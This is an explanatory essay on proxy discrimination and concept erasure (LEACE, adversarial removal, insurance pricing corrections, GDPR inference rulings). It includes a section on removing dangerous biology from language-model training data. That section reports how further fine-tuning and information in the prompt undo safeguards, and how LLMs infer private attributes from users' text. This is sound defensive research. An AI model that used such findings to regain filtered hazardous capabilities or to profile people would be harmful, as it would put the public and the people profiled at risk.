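The simplest procedure is to measure each column's correlation with the attribute, delete the columns above some threshold and train the model on the rest. This guarantees only that no single remaining column is a strong proxy. In the earlier example of 101 cues that are each right 60% of the time, every cue has a correlation of 0.2 with the group. A threshold of 0.25 would remove none of them, and a majority vote would still be right 98% of the time.

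Screening columns one by one also misses pairs that reveal the attribute only in combination, like the two yes-or-no answers in the earlier example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that one half of such a pair can be missing from the dataset. Suppose a hospital releases a code that is 1 if a patient has either a certain diagnosis or a certain treatment but not both, and 0 otherwise. The code alone may reveal nothing about treatment, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out whether the patient had the treatment. A dataset that passes the hospital's test can therefore still reveal the attribute once the recipient adds one column of its own.

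A better screen is to train a model to predict the attribute from all the remaining columns together, and to delete more columns until the prediction fails. This catches any combination the model can learn, but it may leave little information for prediction. In Gillis's mortgage test, deleting ten variables moved predictions closer to the average. The result also depends on a firm's customers. Lindholm and colleagues point out that the same input can be correlated with a protected attribute at one insurer and not at another. A rule against correlated inputs would bar the first insurer from using a genuine risk factor that the second could still use.

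### Hiding the attribute from an adversary

A developer can transform the data instead of deleting columns. A neural network turns a text or image into a representation, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that later steps use in place of the original. If that list contains no information about the attribute, then by the data-processing inequality no program can recover the attribute from the list alone.

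Adversarial training tries to produce representations of text that don't reveal a protected attribute. It uses three networks. An encoder turns each text into a representation, a classifier uses the representation for the main task, and an adversary uses it to predict the protected attribute. Each round of training adjusts the adversary to predict the attribute more accurately, and adjusts the encoder to help the classifier and make the adversary less accurate. The developer hopes to end with a classifier that works and an adversary that does no better than chance.

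Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on about 160,000 tweets for each task. The main task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, or whether it had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that random guessing was right half the time, and the adversary's accuracy settled at about 50% during training. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets.

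| Main task | Hidden attribute | Recovered without adversarial training | Recovered after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's failure was a poor measure of how much information remained. Training had removed hardly any of the information about a person's sex. The likely reason is that the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, which it can do by moving the information into a pattern that this adversary has not yet learned to detect. Using larger adversaries or several at once removed more of the information, but never all of it. Accuracy on the main task fell by no more than 2.7 points.

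A program assigned the race labels based on tweeters' location and wording, so the test was more about dialect than race. Either way, a developer's report that its adversary failed is not evidence that the information was removed, so the auditor should train a new classifier on the finished encoder's output.

### Linear erasure and its guarantee

A linear classifier makes predictions from a sum of the numbers in a representation, each multiplied by a fixed weight. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that, under the usual training objectives, such a classifier can't predict group membership any better than by giving everyone the same prediction if and only if every group has the same average representation.

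LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the data. It first rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. Next it finds the directions that are correlated with the attribute and removes them, then it reverses the rescaling. In symbols,

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu)$$

where *x* is a representation, *μ* is the average one, *W* does the rescaling, *W*⁺ reverses it and *P* picks out the directions correlated with the attribute. For an attribute with two groups there is only one such direction, so a representation of 768 numbers loses very little.

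Belrose and colleagues used a method called LEACE to remove gender from representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than chance at recovering gender, while accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when the researchers retrained that classifier on the edited representations.

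Erasing a concept harms a model's performance more when the model depends on that concept. Belrose and colleagues also removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. The smallest LLaMA model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions instead.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose every man has a score of 0, while half of women score −1 and half score 1. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression learns nothing from the score, but a program that checks whether the score is 0 identifies everyone's sex. He and colleagues found the same weakness in real representations when they applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using four image models. A linear classifier scored an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the photographs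 used to fit LEACE, as guaranteed, and about 0.55 on new ones. A small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

He and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Tubes are a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so the permitted diagnosis is a proxy for the hidden attribute. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could identify which patients had tubes with an AUC of 0.886.

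| Task (AUC) | Original | After LEACE | After the conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detect a tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detect a tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The last row shows that the shared data still reveals something beyond the diagnosis after LEACE, though an auditor who compared 0.804 with 0.886 might conclude that it doesn't. LEACE also made linear detection of collapsed lungs much worse, because it removed part of the diagnosis to hide the tube.

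The conditional version removes the average difference between images with and without a tube separately for each diagnosis, so the diagnosis itself still reveals something about whether a tube is present. He and colleagues prove that when the permitted fact and the hidden attribute are associated, no method can equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis without making the diagnosis undetectable to linear classifiers. The custodian therefore has to choose one or the other. The medical evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of attributes, and few of the images showed a tube but no collapsed lung, so the exact figures are less certain than the proof.

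### The price of hiding a group

That conflict is one case of a more general trade-off. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, consider any yes-or-no prediction that is independent of group membership, as it must be if the representation behind it contains no information about the group. They prove that

$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\;\ge\;|p_A-p_B|$$

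where *p* is the share of each group that truly has the outcome and each error is the share of that group the model gets wrong.

Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay a loan. A lender that cannot distinguish the groups approves the same share of each. If it approves 70%, it must reject people who would have repaid, amounting to at least 10% of group A, and approve people who will default, amounting to at least 10% of group B. If it approves 80%, it could make no mistakes in group A but would get at least 20% of group B wrong. Either way, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, and a better algorithm cannot lower that minimum.

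Nearly all of this error can fall on a small group without much effect on overall accuracy. If group B makes up 5% of applicants and all 20 points fall on it, the lender's overall error rate is only 1%. The theorem sets a minimum for the errors but does not predict how many more a lender will make by hiding the group. A lender that already gets 15% of each group wrong is above the minimum, and hiding the group might add few errors. When the groups have equal repayment rates, the minimum is zero.

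### Nonlinear erasure

Researchers have been slower to find methods that also defeat nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can do this in general without damaging the data, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in something like encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still called the problem largely open.

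Two methods from 2026 come much closer to removing the hidden information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure of dependence that is zero only if two variables are independent. Obliviator trains an encoder to reduce this measure, then rearranges the result so that useful information is easier to keep. It repeats both steps until classifiers can barely beat chance at predicting the hidden attribute. On three standard tests, the best earlier methods had left the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance.

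*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a simpler method. An encoder produces a reduced representation, and a decoder rebuilds the original from it. The decoder also receives the person's gender, so the representation doesn't have to include it, and a penalty discourages any remaining dependence between the two. On the same kind of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used, classifiers then identified gender about 56% of the time, roughly chance level for that dataset, and profession about 74% of the time. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when it could use the true professions during training.

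Simai and colleagues prove that their method hides gender completely and keeps all other information if the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly, the reduced representation is fully independent of gender, and the other information was already independent of gender. The last condition fails for these biographies because some professions have many more women than others. A program that identified every nurse correctly would also reveal something about gender. The experiments show that the tested classifiers failed to recover gender, but they don't prove that every future classifier will fail.

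These methods all need examples labelled with the attribute. Akbari and colleagues found that an unrepresentative sample made the trade-off worse. Erasure also protects only the edited representation, so a firm that keeps the original biographies can create a new, unedited one from them.

### Rewriting text

Text that people will read can't be replaced with a list of numbers. The standard remedy is to mask names, places, dates and similar items. In the invented islander's posts, a masking program would remove "Channel Tunnel" but leave the tattie holidays, the essays and the ferry that brings the bread. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which GPT-4 still inferred 62% of attributes on SynthPAI, the benchmark of invented users, after Microsoft's Azure service had masked the text. The closely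 related GPT-4o inferred 71% from the unmasked text.

Language models can do better if one guesses the writer's attributes and explains which details led to each guess, and another rewrites those details in more general terms. The two then repeat the process. "Tattie holidays" might become "school holidays", and the missing ferry might become a late delivery. Yan and colleagues add a list of the words that most influenced the guess, taken from a model's internal attention scores. After GPT-4o rewrote the text this way, another copy of GPT-4o could infer 34% of the SynthPAI attributes, compared with 42% after an earlier rewriting method.

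The remaining leakage varied a great deal by attribute when the older Llama 2 model made the guesses.

| Attribute | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 83.8% | 15.0% |
| Sex | 79.3% | 52.8% |
| Location | 73.6% | 6.9% |
| Relationship status | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| Income | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Occupation | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| Age | 36.4% | 23.6% |
| Education | 16.0% | 14.7% |

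Rewriting worked best on places, which are usually inferred from a few specific details. Yan and colleagues see the results for sex and income as a basic limit of anonymisation, since an attacker can always guess among a few options. But guessing a writer's sex correctly 53% of the time may reveal almost nothing. The table would be more informative if it also showed the score for guessing without the text.

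Better protection removed some of the text's meaning. When GPT-3.5 did both the rewriting and the guessing, adding the list of influential words reduced correct guesses from 31.4% to 26.9%, but it also lowered the text's quality from 86.8 to 80.8 out of 100, according to a language model that judged meaning, readability and invented details. These benchmark texts are short. Someone with years of posts would have to rewrite many of them consistently, because GraphProfiler could still make most of its inferences after the most revealing posts were deleted from long Reddit histories.

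Rewriting can also hide emotion. Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025), in *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, ran short texts through the tone settings built into Apple's devices and measured how well several models could still identify the emotion. In one dataset, one model recognised every angry text before rewriting, about 60% after the "Professional" setting and 40% after "Friendly". The "Concise" setting made little difference, presumably because shortening a message doesn't remove the anger.

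Those drops probably overstate the protection. The study used only 40 texts for each emotion, and some came from the models' training data, which would inflate the scores on the originals. The models had also trained only on unedited text. An employer who trained a model on "Friendly" rewrites of angry emails might recover some of the lost accuracy, as Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifier did. Rewriting also has a drawback for the employee, since a complaint that no longer sounds angry may not get the rota changed.

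### Correcting the price instead of the data

A firm can also keep its inputs unchanged and remove the proxy effect from the decision. The economists Pope and Sydnor proposed an early version in which the firm fits a model that includes the protected attribute, then makes predictions with that attribute set to the population average for everyone. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* cites their method as a forerunner of its own. Gillis found a similar approach unstable when many inputs are correlated.

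The discrimination-free price extends this idea to any kind of model. For a customer with permitted inputs *x*, it is

$$h(x)=\sum_d m(x,d)\,P(d)$$

where *m*(*x*, *d*) is the expected cost for someone with those inputs in group *d*, and *P*(*d*) is the group's share of all customers. In the earlier formula for a model that leaves out the attribute, the weight was *P*(*d* | *x*), which contains the guess at the driver's sex. Using *P*(*d*) instead gives everyone the same mix of men and women.

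In the car insurance example, the corrected price is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 in both places. The table also covers the second country, where only the roads affect the cost, and a third case in which men cost 100 more than women and city driving adds 50.

| What affects cost | Price without sex (city / country) | Corrected price (city / country) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex only | 180 / 120 | 150 / 150 |
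| Place only | 180 / 120 | 180 / 120 |
| Both | 230 / 120 | 200 / 150 |

The correction changes the prices of the first insurer, which discriminates by proxy, but not those of the second. In the third case it keeps the 50 that city driving really adds and removes the other 60. Complete erasure would remove the real effect of city driving as well. To hide sex fully, the second insurer would have to ignore place and charge everyone 150, even though its city roads are more dangerous.

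Groups can still pay different amounts on average under the corrected price. In the second country, men still pay 36 more than women because more of them live in the city. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example in which the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction, so the price involves no proxy discrimination. The price still fails three common tests of group fairness: that prices are independent of group, that prices are independent of group among people with the same claims, and that claims are independent of group among people who pay the same price. This result, which Lindholm and colleagues call puzzling, mostly shows that removing proxies and equalising groups are different aims.

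The correction can also leave an insurer short of money. Suppose insuring a man in the city costs 300, insuring anyone else costs 100, and the average cost is 180. The formula charges 200 in the city and 100 in the country, an average of 150, which leaves the insurer 30 short per driver. The method allows other weights. Pricing as if 80% of drivers were men would close the gap but raise the city price to 260. With several protected attributes, there are more weightings to choose from. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes combining the separate corrections through a kind of weighted centre.

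### Obtaining the attribute

The insurer can quote a new customer the corrected price without knowing their sex, but it needs to know the sex of enough past customers to estimate what men and women cost to insure in each place. A ban on using sex as an input may have stopped the insurer from collecting that information.

Some laws separate collecting an attribute from using it in a decision. The European Commission's guidance on the Test-Achats ruling lets insurers record customers' sex for internal purposes, such as checking that total premiums will cover claims. American mortgage lenders record race for monitoring, but they would risk breaching Regulation B if they trained a model on it, even to remove its effect. In Europe, the GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health without a specific justification, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted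 in 2024, added a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems who strictly need such data to detect and correct bias.

Collecting the data creates its own privacy risks. A file of customers' religions can leak, and a later owner may put it to another use. Customers may also refuse to answer or lie, particularly if they suspect the answer will affect their price.

*A multi-task network approach* describes a neural network that needs less data. It takes only permitted inputs, estimates a cost for each group, and learns to predict the attribute for customers who have not disclosed it. On synthetic insurance data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every record was complete, and much more accurate than a network trained only on the complete records when many lacked the attribute. Real customers may withhold the attribute for reasons that the synthetic data doesn't reflect.

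*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with insurers that hold only a disguised version of the sensitive attribute. One simple disguise is randomised response, in which each customer has, say, a 75% chance of answering truthfully and otherwise gives the opposite answer. If 60% of the recorded answers are "man", the insurer can work out that about 70% of customers are men, without being sure whether any particular customer is. The same arithmetic can recover average costs by group, but the added noise means the insurer needs more customers for a reliable estimate.

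Firms that cannot ask can estimate. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the method behind the lending audit, starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and updates it with the person's address:

$$P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname, area})\;\propto\;P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname})\times P(\text{area}\mid\text{race})$$

Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to one in 1,000 of the country's Black residents but only one in 5,000 of its white residents. The odds that someone with that surname who lives there is Black are then 5 to 1, so the method gives an 83% chance. It assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in the area whatever their surname.

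Even small errors in these estimates can weaken the correction substantially. If the car insurer's record of sex were wrong for a random 20% of drivers, the formula would charge 172 in the city and 128 in the country, a gap of 44. The uncorrected gap was 60, and the correct gap is zero. With 5% errors, a gap of 16 would remain. An insurer that knows the error rate, as it does with randomised response, can allow for it. Errors in estimates of race are harder to undo because they vary with neighbourhood and income.

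Using the address to estimate a driver's group causes a further problem when the pricing model also uses the address. An insurer that estimated each driver's sex from address alone could not correct its prices at all, because the estimate would add no information beyond the address. When race is estimated from address and surname, only the surname can separate the effect of race from that of the address, and many Black and white Americans share surnames.

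## Dangerous capabilities in models trained without the relevant data

A lender may withhold one fact about each applicant, such as race, from its model. The developer of a general language model may want to withhold a whole subject, such as how to make a biological weapon, and can try to do so by leaving the relevant documents out of the training data. A legislator can take a similar approach by singling out models trained on a specified kind of data. Both approaches assume that a model will not acquire a capability without the data most closely related to it.

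The permitted inputs are now all the documents left in the training data after filtering, which can number in the hundreds of millions. A model can still learn about an excluded subject if the filter missed some of the relevant material. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was trained on English documents, but it picked up some basic French from short phrases quoted in a few of them, as Rathi and Radford (2026) recount in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Even if the filter misses nothing, a model can work out the excluded subject from documents that the filter was right to keep.

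### Naming a city from its distances

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to infer a fact from hints scattered across its training documents, none of which states the fact, and to use it later without seeing those documents again. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or training the finished models further on a smaller dataset.

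The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". Each training example contained one fact about a labelled city, for instance that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so none was close enough to reveal the labelled city's location. The examples also included compass directions, although the paper's summary mentions only distances.

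One distance places the hidden city on a circle around the known one. A second circle crosses the first in at most two places, and a third usually shows which is correct. The researchers added errors of up to 200 km to the distances, so the model had to combine more than three examples. An inspector who read the training documents one at a time would never find the word "Paris" attached to the label, just as neither of the two yes-or-no answers reveals a person's group on its own.

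After this training, GPT-3.5 correctly named a labelled city 56% of the time. Random guessing among the five cities involved would have been right about 20% of the time. GPT-3.5 also picked a typical local dish from five options 57% of the time, even when the other four came from nearby countries. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

The effect was unreliable. The researchers used famous cities because GPT-3.5 had a strong bias towards them. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to other cities in Turkey. An instruction also helped the models by telling them that the labels were codes for real cities. In another task, the training data came from a mixture of two simple mathematical functions, with no label to suggest that anything was hidden. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline at identifying the two functions, but still did poorly. Treutlein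 and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

The city test also differs from the case that worries developers, because GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect it with a new label. A model whose developer had removed a hazardous fact would lack such knowledge. In a closer comparison, the models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. They could often write down its definition, even for functions such as *x* + 883 that had probably been rare in their training data, but this is a much simpler task than reconstructing a laboratory procedure.

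Later studies have found similar effects in other settings. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models that were trained on examples of insecure code and could then report that the code they write is insecure. Another model learned to give birds their 19th-century names and began to behave as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats the insecure-code result as the same kind of reasoning as the city test. These findings make it less likely that the effect was peculiar to maps or to GPT-3.5. But they concern a model's own behaviour, which every training example illustrates, so they do not show how often a current model could reconstruct a missing technical fact. The city test probably understates what current models could do with the same hints, because it did not let the models reason in writing before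 answering.

### Removing a subject before training

The most direct way to test whether a model lacks a capability without the relevant documents is to train the same model with and without them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They wanted the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are fairly harmless themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know.

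The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. The strong version removed every document with at least two of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the weaker version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it classified as safe, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

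The result was hard to measure because a model can score well above chance on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge without knowing any biology. Each question has four options, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%, so its score was barely higher. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

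The filtered models scored at about chance on the second test. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model but still better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or ordinary school and college biology. They acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the excluded subject. Under this training, filtering held up more than ten times as long as the best existing safeguards, which developers add after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This suggests that the usual safeguards suppress what a model has already learned, whereas filtering prevents it from learning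 much of that material.

O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that the protection is permanent. They note that 300 million tokens is not much data, and that someone able to train a model for a short time could probably afford to continue. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce. How much protection that obstacle gives depends on who else holds such data and whether they publish it.

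### Information supplied in the prompt

Models trained on filtered data can still use information about the excluded subject when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on the excluded subject, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the summary was included.

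A rule about training data does not cover the text in a model's prompt, so a language model that can search the web may regain much of what its developer removed. The researchers note that the model may add little, since a person who can find a document through a search tool could often have found it without the model. That is less reassuring when the hard part is understanding the document or combining it with others, because a capable model would help most there.

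Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, did better here. It alters a trained model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject, and models altered this way resisted answering even when given the text. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, though no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

The same weakness could be an advantage for a company that runs its model on its own servers. It could leave hazardous biology out of the training data and connect the model to a restricted database only for vetted researchers. The company would then control access to the knowledge separately from access to the model. This would not work for a model that anyone can download, because its developer cannot control what users put in the prompt.

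Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Earlier studies removed offensive and harmful text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness does not depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering is a poor way to prevent most of the inferences about people that input-based prohibitions target, because the cues that link words to anger, or a dialect to a group of speakers, occur throughout ordinary text.

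### Filtering in larger models

It is reasonable to worry that larger models will need less leftover data to learn a subject that developers tried to filter out. Rathi and Radford tested how the effect of filtering changes with size in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology.

Researchers compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. Removing only words and phrases suits cases like the French phrases in GPT-2's training data, where a document about something else contains a small amount of relevant text. It reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, but reduced biology ability less.

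Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the phrase-filtered one on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the document-filtered one with about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects far from medicine and slightly worse on biology.

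This is good evidence against the worry at the sizes tested, but the largest model was only about a quarter the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Medicine is also a broad subject, so a model that misses most of it has little from which to infer the rest. A single hazardous technique might be easier to infer from neighbouring knowledge that the developer wants to keep. The filtered models were harder to retrain than ones with a safeguard added later, but larger filtered models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to regain medical ability.

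Rathi and Radford also tested the argument that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse to discuss it. They trained their largest models to decline health questions and answer others. The model trained without the medical phrases refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. They think it had learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. Models trained with whole documents removed did badly at the same task and often refused harmless questions too.

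Their filter selects text about medicine, so it catches some passages that don't make a model better at medicine and misses some that do. A developer therefore faces the same difficulty as a lender looking for proxies for race, except that training text has no column headings to inspect. Labelling text by subject worked well enough in these experiments, but it is unclear whether it would for a narrower and more hazardous subject.

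Developers' descriptions of their filtering tend to be brief. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that Beam's developer filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information from its training data. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none explained precisely what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result. Outsiders can't tell from such statements whether a model lacks a capability.

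### A threshold for biological sequences

The United States briefly had a reporting rule whose threshold depended on a model's training data. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about powerful models they were developing, including how they protected the models from theft and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

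The order used the type of training data to decide which developers had to report, but did not ban such models or restrict their data. It still raises the same problem as an input-based prohibition, since a model outside the rule could have much the same abilities as one covered by it.

*Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI written while the order was in force, identified a gap in the lower threshold, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. Galactica, a language model trained mostly on scientific text, used more than 10²³ operations and learned from large biological databases. The lower threshold probably did not apply to it because biological data made up less than half of its training data.

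The gap grows with the size of the model. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, and that a model using 10²⁵ operations would typically be trained on about 10 trillion tokens. If the average sequence had 200 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and each counted as one token, the sequences would come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the training data. Such a model could be trained on all of them without meeting either reporting threshold. Epoch AI warned that it might equal or surpass a smaller model trained only on biology, which would have to be reported.

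"Primarily" works much like "solely" in the AI Act's ban on crime prediction, because adding other data takes the system outside the rule. Here, that may happen without any intent to evade the rule, since general-purpose developers include scientific databases to give their models scientific knowledge.

The threshold could also miss specialised models, which need less computing power. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models use about ten times as much as specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The rule could also be too broad, because it treated all biological sequences alike. Only about 2% of the entries in one major protein database came from viruses, so a developer who removed every viral sequence from the training data would still have had to report. The only model that Epoch AI found clearly above the lower threshold came from Tsinghua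 University and a Chinese company, over which the Commerce Department presumably had little power.

Elsewhere, the order recognised that pieces of data can be harmless alone but risky in combination, and it told federal agencies to look for that risk when they reviewed their own data for release. The reporting rule had no equivalent. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed a narrower trigger that would have addressed some of the rule's faults, covering models trained with less computing power if they used especially sensitive biological data.

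President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. It had been in force for less than 15 months, which was too short to show whether developers would change their training data to avoid it.

### Restricting access to the data

Some researchers want to control hazardous biological data before it reaches developers, who at present largely decide for themselves whether to exclude it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that some developers have left virus data out of their models without expert guidance on which data matters, while the data remains on the web for others to use. Leaving certain viruses out of genome models' training data weakened the models' abilities with those viruses, but the effect did not last.

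*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Each higher level covers a narrower set of data about viruses, based on how much that data might help a model acquire dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Condition for access | Examples of safeguards |
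|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access | Records of who used the data, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| 3 | Approval of the intended use | Work inside a secure research environment, checks on how users type |
| 4 | Screening in advance | The same environment, with facial recognition |

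In a secure research environment, scientists bring their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check what leaves. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training very large models. The two highest levels would also rely on biometric data to confirm that the person at the keyboard is the one who received permission.

The proposal depends on the assumption that a capability requires closely related data, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. They note that some existing models already make relevant predictions without a type of data that the framework treats as particularly important. They write that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of less sensitive data. The boundaries between levels will remain informed guesses until someone runs the experiments they call for, which would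 add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect, much as O'Brien and colleagues did for text.

The rules would apply only to newly created data, so they could slow the growth of dangerous capabilities but not recall data that is already public. That limit is sensible, because trying to withdraw files that thousands of people have copied would mostly burden those who comply. New measurements are also expensive and require expertise, so a government has a better chance of controlling them than of controlling software. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write precise definitions, and they want the rules to bind private companies as well as scientists with public grants. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a shorter proposal in *Science*, likewise recommends restricting only a narrow set of data and reviewing the restrictions regularly.

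Such controls could delay useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post replying to the *Science* proposal, asks how the proposal would have worked in the first days of the pandemic, when scientists needed to share data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But scientists may need the data to find out that an outbreak is significant, so the exception would have to take effect within days and on incomplete evidence.

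NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes restricting access to the tools rather than their training data. Providers would sort biological AI tools by risk and verify that users of the riskier ones have a legitimate purpose. This could cover a model that became dangerous after learning only from unrestricted data, because it does not depend on guessing which data produced a capability. But it requires a provider who controls access, and the vast majority of the nearly one hundred biological sequence models that Epoch AI examined were free for anyone to download.

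## Rules that target the inference or the outcome

A rule that bans an input fails when other data carry the same information, whether the withheld data describe viruses or job applicants. Legislators can instead regulate what a system infers about a person, or the pattern in the resulting decisions. European courts have moved data protection law a long way towards regulating inferences. American civil rights law has regulated outcomes since the 1970s, but the federal government is now withdrawing from that approach while some states extend it.

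### A spouse's name

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Its wording left open whether the prohibition covers only data that state a sensitive fact directly, or also data from which someone could infer it. That question reached the EU's Court of Justice in a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* recounts that the case began when the head of one such body failed to file a declaration and was sanctioned.

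An official's name alongside their spouse's usually reveals the official's sexual orientation, even though the spouse's name is not sensitive in itself. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the Court ruled that publishing the spouse's name counts as processing a special category of data. It was enough that a reader could learn the orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

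Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" race, political opinions or religion, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Concerning" suggests a more direct link, so on a literal reading the article might protect inferred political opinions but not inferred sexual orientation. The Court rejected that distinction because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would undermine the stronger protection that Article 9 is meant to give.

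The inference in this case was unusually easy, and the Court's formal answer covers only publication and sexual orientation, but its reasoning applies much more broadly. It even goes beyond a strictly inference-based rule, since Article 9 applied because somebody else could make the inference, although the ethics commission had not inferred anything about anyone.

### Medicines, websites and advertisements

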